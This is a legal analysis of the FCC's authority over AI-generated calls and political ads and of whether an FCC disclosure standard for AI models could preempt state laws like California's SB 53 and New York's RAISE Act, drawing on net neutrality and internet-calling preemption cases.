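The FCC has authority over some uses of AI in calls and broadcasts that Congress has given it power to regulate. On 8 February 2024, the FCC (2024) announced a unanimous ruling that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, a 1991 law that restricts automated calls. The FCC's news release overstated the ruling by calling such robocalls illegal. The law firm Wiley Rein explained in *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024) that the calls remain lawful if callers follow the existing restrictions. Telemarketers, for example, generally need the recipient's prior written consent, according to Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024). The rule applies even when a live agent controls the artificial voice.

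The consent requirement still applied in October 2026, when the FCC was considering a request to relax it. The Club for Growth, a conservative group, had asked for a waiver that would let political groups make unsolicited calls to mobile phones with artificial voices, according to ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026). No decision was publicly known by early December. Since *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025), federal trial courts no longer have to follow the FCC's reading of the 1991 law in private lawsuits, although they could easily conclude on their own that a synthetic voice is artificial.

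The FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (August 2024) proposed to define an AI-generated call and require callers to tell people when they were consenting to or receiving one. Carr, then a commissioner, issued a separate statement but did not dissent.

He did dissent from the FCC's proposal on political advertisements, which it had adopted a month earlier. The proposal, as published in the Federal Register (2024), would require radio and television stations, and cable and satellite companies that originate programming, to announce on air when a political advertisement contained AI-generated content and to include a notice in their online political advertising files. Broadcasters would have to ask advertisers whether they had used AI, according to CommLawCenter's *FCC Attempts to Regulate Artificial Intelligence in Political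 Advertising*, which reported a party-line vote of 3 to 2.

The FCC based its claim of authority on broadcasters' duty to serve the public interest and on provisions of the Act on candidates' airtime, political records and sponsor identification. Rummel and Bowser, in *FCC Chairwoman Circulates Proposed Rulemaking Requiring Disclosure of AI-Generated Content*, also named the Bipartisan Campaign Reform Act of 2002. FIRE, a free-speech group, disputed even this authority, telling the FCC that it lacked the power to adopt the rule. The FCC does not appear to have adopted either of its 2024 proposals, though their formal status is unclear.

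In *Statement of Commissioner Brendan Carr, Dissenting*, Carr (2024) argued that Congress had not given the FCC "freewheeling authority" over AI in political advertising. He wrote that the Act's provisions on political advertising were narrow, and that the FCC could not expand them by pointing to its general power over radio. After *Loper Bright*, he added, courts would give the FCC's "novel interpretation" no deference. He also objected that the theory had "no limiting principle", and asked why the FCC would stop at AI or at disclosures.

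Carr's dissent does not strictly contradict his later interest in section 253, because part of it concerned political speech and the separate powers of the Federal Election Commission. The dissent is harder to reconcile with a disclosure standard for AI models. Carr wrote that the authority the FCC was claiming extended only to broadcast, cable and satellite television, not to streaming services or social media. An AI developer with no FCC licence is at least as far outside that authority as a streaming service.

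## Whether an FCC standard would displace state laws in court

If the FCC adopted a disclosure standard for AI models and declared that it overrode state laws, a court would probably begin with *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986). In that case, the Supreme Court held that a federal agency can preempt state law only when it acts within the power Congress gave it. The FCC had changed how telephone companies depreciated their equipment, which affects how quickly they recover its cost from customers, and had told state regulators to use the new methods when setting prices for calls within their states.

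The states won by five votes to two. Section 2(b) of the Communications Act denies the FCC jurisdiction over communication service within a state, and the Court held that the agency could not avoid that limit by citing a federal policy of promoting competition. "An agency may not confer power upon itself," Justice Brennan wrote. He distinguished earlier cases that fall under what lawyers call the impossibility exception, in which nobody could separate the interstate part of a service from the part within a state. In one, North Carolina had tried to stop customers from connecting their own telephones unless they used them only for interstate calls, which would have made the FCC's permission to connect them almost useless.

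Section 2(b) may matter little for AI, because it protects state control over carriers' services, and AI developers are not usually carriers. But every agency needs authority from Congress to override state law, so the FCC would still have to show that Congress gave it power over developers.

Judges have disagreed about whether the FCC can block states from regulating a service that it has chosen not to regulate itself. This matters for AI because the FCC might find it easier to declare that AI models should stay unregulated than to justify a disclosure requirement.

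### Rulings for the FCC

Spiwak calls this strategy "preemption by nonregulation", and his main early example is the FCC's 2004 Pulver order. The order concerned Free World Dialup, which let its members talk to one another over the internet. The FCC classified the service as an information service and said that state rules treating it like a telephone company "would almost certainly pose a conflict with our policy of nonregulation".

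The FCC gave two main reasons. Congress had declared in section 230 of the Communications Act that US policy was to keep the internet "unfettered by Federal or State regulation". Free World Dialup also could not tell which calls stayed within a state without installing tracking systems it had no other use for. The FCC added that a small company would lose the advantage of reaching a global market from one server if it had to satisfy more than 50 regulatory regimes. AI developers make much the same complaint about state AI laws. But the Pulver order was the FCC's own view of its powers, and the agency acknowledged that most states had not yet created an outright conflict.

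The federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit, which covers Minnesota and six other states, accepted much of this reasoning in *Minnesota Public Utilities Commission v. FCC* (2007). Minnesota had tried to apply its telephone regulations to Vonage, an internet calling company, and the FCC had preempted them. The court upheld the FCC under the impossibility exception. It agreed that companies had no practical way to locate an internet caller and did not have to develop one just so that states could regulate them. It also wrote that whenever a state regulates an information service, its regulation "conflicts with the federal policy of nonregulation". The case did not require the court to go that far, since the FCC had not decided whether internet calling was an information service.

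In *Charter v. Lange* (2018), the same court made that sentence a holding. Minnesota's regulator wanted to apply state telephone rules to the internet calling service of Charter, a cable company. The FCC had still not classified such services, so the court itself decided that Charter's was an information service and that federal law therefore preempted the state's regulation. The case is the best appellate precedent for a company that wants to rely on a federal decision not to regulate.

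The Supreme Court declined to review the case in 2019, but Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Gorsuch, questioned the lower court's reasoning. Thomas thought it "doubtful whether a federal policy", let alone a policy of nonregulation, counts as law under the Supremacy Clause. He wrote that such a policy probably does not determine anyone's rights or obligations, and that even a final agency decision should preempt state law only where the statute's text supports it. His opinion binds no court. A formal disclosure rule would meet his objection about finality because it would be a final decision, but the FCC would still have to find support for it in the Communications Act.

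The internet calling cases also help the FCC less on AI, because the agency already had some regulatory power over internet calling services and has never had any over AI developers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Stepping In* (2025), a report on the FCC's preemption powers, the agency has used its ancillary authority to impose some requirements on internet calls that connect to the public telephone network.

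### Rulings against the FCC

The FCC tried preemption by nonregulation on a much larger scale in its 2018 order on broadband. The order moved broadband to Title I, repealed most net neutrality rules, and barred states from restoring those rules or imposing stricter requirements on any aspect of broadband it addressed. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), the D.C. Circuit upheld the reclassification and the FCC's transparency rule but struck down the preemption.

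The court reasoned that the FCC has express power over the services in Titles II, III and VI of the Act, and ancillary power only to help carry out its duties under those titles. By moving broadband to Title I, the FCC had given up the power it needed. The court wrote that where the FCC cannot regulate, "it equally lacks the power to preempt state law".

The court rejected both of the FCC's legal grounds for the preemption. The first, the impossibility exception, helps decide whether a matter belongs to the FCC or the states, but it applies only where Congress has already given the FCC power to regulate. The second, the federal policy of nonregulation, failed because section 230 only states a policy. The FCC also pointed out that when it forbears from (decides not to apply) a Title II requirement, the Act bars states from enforcing it. The court answered that the FCC could not use a Title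 II power after taking broadband out of Title II.

Judge Stephen Williams dissented on preemption. He expected the strictest state's rules to govern the whole country, because internet providers cannot separate traffic within a state from traffic that crosses state lines. As he summarised the majority's position, the FCC may free the internet from Title II, but "It just can't give its decision any effect in the real world." He thought it odd that the FCC could protect a service from state regulation if it regulated that service lightly under Title II, but not if it chose the still lighter approach of Title I.

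Williams's position was also supported by *Arkansas Electric Cooperative v. Arkansas Public Service Commission* (1983), in which the Supreme Court said that a federal decision to leave an area unregulated can preempt state law as fully as a decision to regulate it. Williams regarded the FCC's power as dormant rather than lost, because the agency could still move broadband back to Title II.

The majority replied that an agency first needs power from Congress before its decision not to regulate can have that effect. But it wrote that the FCC could still invoke conflict preemption if it could explain how a particular state practice "actually undermines the 2018 Order". The court did not decide whether the order preempted any specific state law, because none was before it. The Harvard Law Review's *Administrative Law Recent Case* warned supporters of net neutrality that the order might still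 defeat state rules if companies challenged them one by one. Williams thought the concession was empty, because under the majority's reasoning there would be no exercise of federal power for a state law to conflict with.

His prediction has held up well so far. California had put the repealed net neutrality rules into a state law, SB 822, which stops internet providers from blocking or slowing traffic or giving priority to companies that pay. Trade associations sought a preliminary injunction, and the Ninth Circuit refused in *ACA Connects v. Bonta* (2022). Judge Schroeder wrote for the court that "only the invocation of federal regulatory authority can preempt state regulatory authority". Without that authority, a conflict between SB 822 and the FCC's policy hardly mattered. The court also found no conflict with the Communications Act, because the provisions the industry cited limit the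 FCC, not the states.

New York went further and regulated prices. Its Affordable Broadband Act requires internet providers to offer low-income households a basic plan for no more than $15 a month or a faster one for no more than $20. A trial court blocked the law, but the Second Circuit reversed in *New York State Telecommunications Association, Inc. v. James* (2024), with Judge Sullivan dissenting. The majority held that the 2018 order had stripped the FCC of authority over broadband prices, so the agency could not stop states from regulating them. It also rejected the argument that Congress had reserved all regulation of interstate communications prices for the federal government.

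In a separate line of cases, courts require a clear statement from Congress before an agency disturbs a state's control over its own government. In *Tennessee v. FCC* (2016), the Sixth Circuit applied that requirement and reversed the FCC's preemption of state limits on city-owned broadband networks in Tennessee and North Carolina. The FCC had relied on section 706 of the Telecommunications Act of 1996. The case helps states defending AI laws only modestly, because it concerned how a state governs its cities rather than how it regulates private companies.

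The rulings on nonregulation are hard to reconcile. The *Mozilla* majority tried to do so by pointing out that nobody had asked the Eighth Circuit in 2007 whether Congress gave the FCC power to preempt. That is a fair reading of the 2007 case, but it does not explain *Charter v. Lange*. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Urges Ninth Circuit To Recognize Preemptive Effect Of FCC's Net Neutrality* (2022) argued that the California ruling had created a circuit split and asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, which the court declined to do.

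Two of the three states with AI transparency laws are covered by appeals court decisions that favour the states. The Congressional Research Service's *ACA Connects v. Bonta* (2022) explains that the Ninth Circuit's decision binds federal courts in that circuit, which includes California. California's AI transparency law is SB 53. The Second Circuit's decision also binds federal courts in New York, which enacted the RAISE Act. Illinois, which has the third law, is in the Seventh Circuit, so neither decision binds federal courts there.

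Even a court that preferred Williams's dissent might not extend it to AI. He started from the premise that Congress had let the FCC classify broadband under either Title I or Title II, and he relied on *Chevron* to find that choice in an ambiguous word. The Supreme Court has since overruled *Chevron*, and the Sixth Circuit held in 2025 that broadband must be an information service. The FCC has never had a similar choice about companies that develop AI models.

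### A hypothetical conflict over incident reports

The proposed disclosure standard would impose a duty, so the rulings on nonregulation would not settle its effect on state laws. Suppose the FCC requires AI developers to report serious incidents within 30 days, while New York requires reports within 72 hours. A developer that discovers an incident at noon on 1 March would have to meet New York's deadline of noon on 4 March and the FCC's deadline of 31 March.

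If Congress has given the FCC power over developers, the FCC could make its rule a ceiling by forbidding states to require earlier reports. The developer could then wait until 31 March. The FCC could cite *City of New York v. FCC* (1988), in which the Supreme Court let the agency stop local governments from setting technical standards for cable television that were stricter than its own. The FCC did not have to prove an actual conflict there, because it had authority over the standards and had made clear that it meant to displace the local ones. New York's other requirements, such as publishing a safety framework, would still apply unless the FCC's ceiling covered them too.

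The FCC might have that power but set no limit on what states can require. The developer could then obey both laws by reporting to both governments on 4 March, so New York's deadline would probably stand. The developer could still argue that New York's 72-hour rule obstructs the federal one. That argument would be reasonable if the FCC had chosen 30 days to give companies time to investigate before reporting, but weak if 30 days was simply the latest date it would accept.

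If the FCC lacks power over developers, both the ceiling and the 30-day duty fail under the *Louisiana* rule. The developer must then report to New York by 4 March and has no duty to the FCC.

The FCC could instead impose no duty and declare that its policy is to leave AI models unregulated. A federal court in New York would have to follow Second Circuit precedent, so New York's 72-hour deadline would almost certainly survive. If Minnesota had the same law, the developer could cite *Charter v. Lange*. Minnesota would answer that Charter sold a communications service, while the developer only builds models.

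### How a challenge would run

A notice of inquiry or a proposed rule does not change anyone's legal duties, so states could object to either but would normally have to wait for a final order before suing. They would then have 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order. If challengers filed promptly in several circuits, a random draw would decide which court heard the case, so California and New York could not count on getting the courts that have already ruled in their favour.

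The 2018 broadband order is a rough guide to timing. The FCC proposed it in May 2017 and adopted it that December, and the D.C. Circuit ruled on it in October 2019, almost two and a half years after the proposal. An FCC order can take effect while a court reviews it, unless the court suspends it. Developers might therefore have a federal defence against state enforcement well before a court decided whether the order was valid.

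Trial courts could also face the question if New York sued a developer for missing the 72-hour deadline and the developer argued that the FCC had preempted that deadline. Until recently, many trial courts would have treated the FCC's order as binding. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025), a medical practice sued over unwanted advertising faxes, and the lower courts followed an FCC ruling that the law on junk faxes did not cover online fax services. The Supreme Court held that a trial court in such a lawsuit is not bound by the agency's interpretation and must interpret the statute for itself, giving the agency's view appropriate respect.

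*McLaughlin* would help New York argue that a trial court should decide independently whether the Communications Act covers AI developers, but it does not guarantee that result. The case involved a private lawsuit under a federal statute, and the Court did not decide whether a state enforcing its own law could challenge an FCC preemption order in the same way. The Court also did not change the rule that direct challenges to an FCC order must go to an appeals court. If that court upheld the order, trial courts in its circuit would have to follow its decision.

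### The route through Congress

Both camps accept that Congress could override state AI laws by statute, which Spiwak calls the "cleanest legal solution". Congress could write the disclosure standard itself, or give an agency power over AI developers and say which state laws the agency may displace. Either approach would avoid the *Louisiana* problem.

The White House's legislative framework of 20 March 2026 recommends that Congress preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens, and that it rely on existing agencies with expertise in their own sectors rather than create a new federal rulemaking body for AI. This approach would be consistent with FCC oversight of AI in telephone networks, but it would not by itself give the FCC power over the companies that build AI models.

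A bill such as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would strengthen the FCC's position only if its text gave the agency that power. If Congress assigned a disclosure standard to the Commerce Department or the FTC, the FCC might have no role. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 would have to be reintroduced.

Congress would also have to decide whether states may require more than the federal standard. On 19 November 2026, Representative Lori Trahan proposed "floor preemption". A federal floor ordinarily sets a minimum that states may exceed. If the floor required incident reports within 30 days, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline, but a state law allowing 60 days would not excuse a developer from the 30-day deadline. Companies that want a single national rule would need Congress to set a ceiling that states could not exceed.
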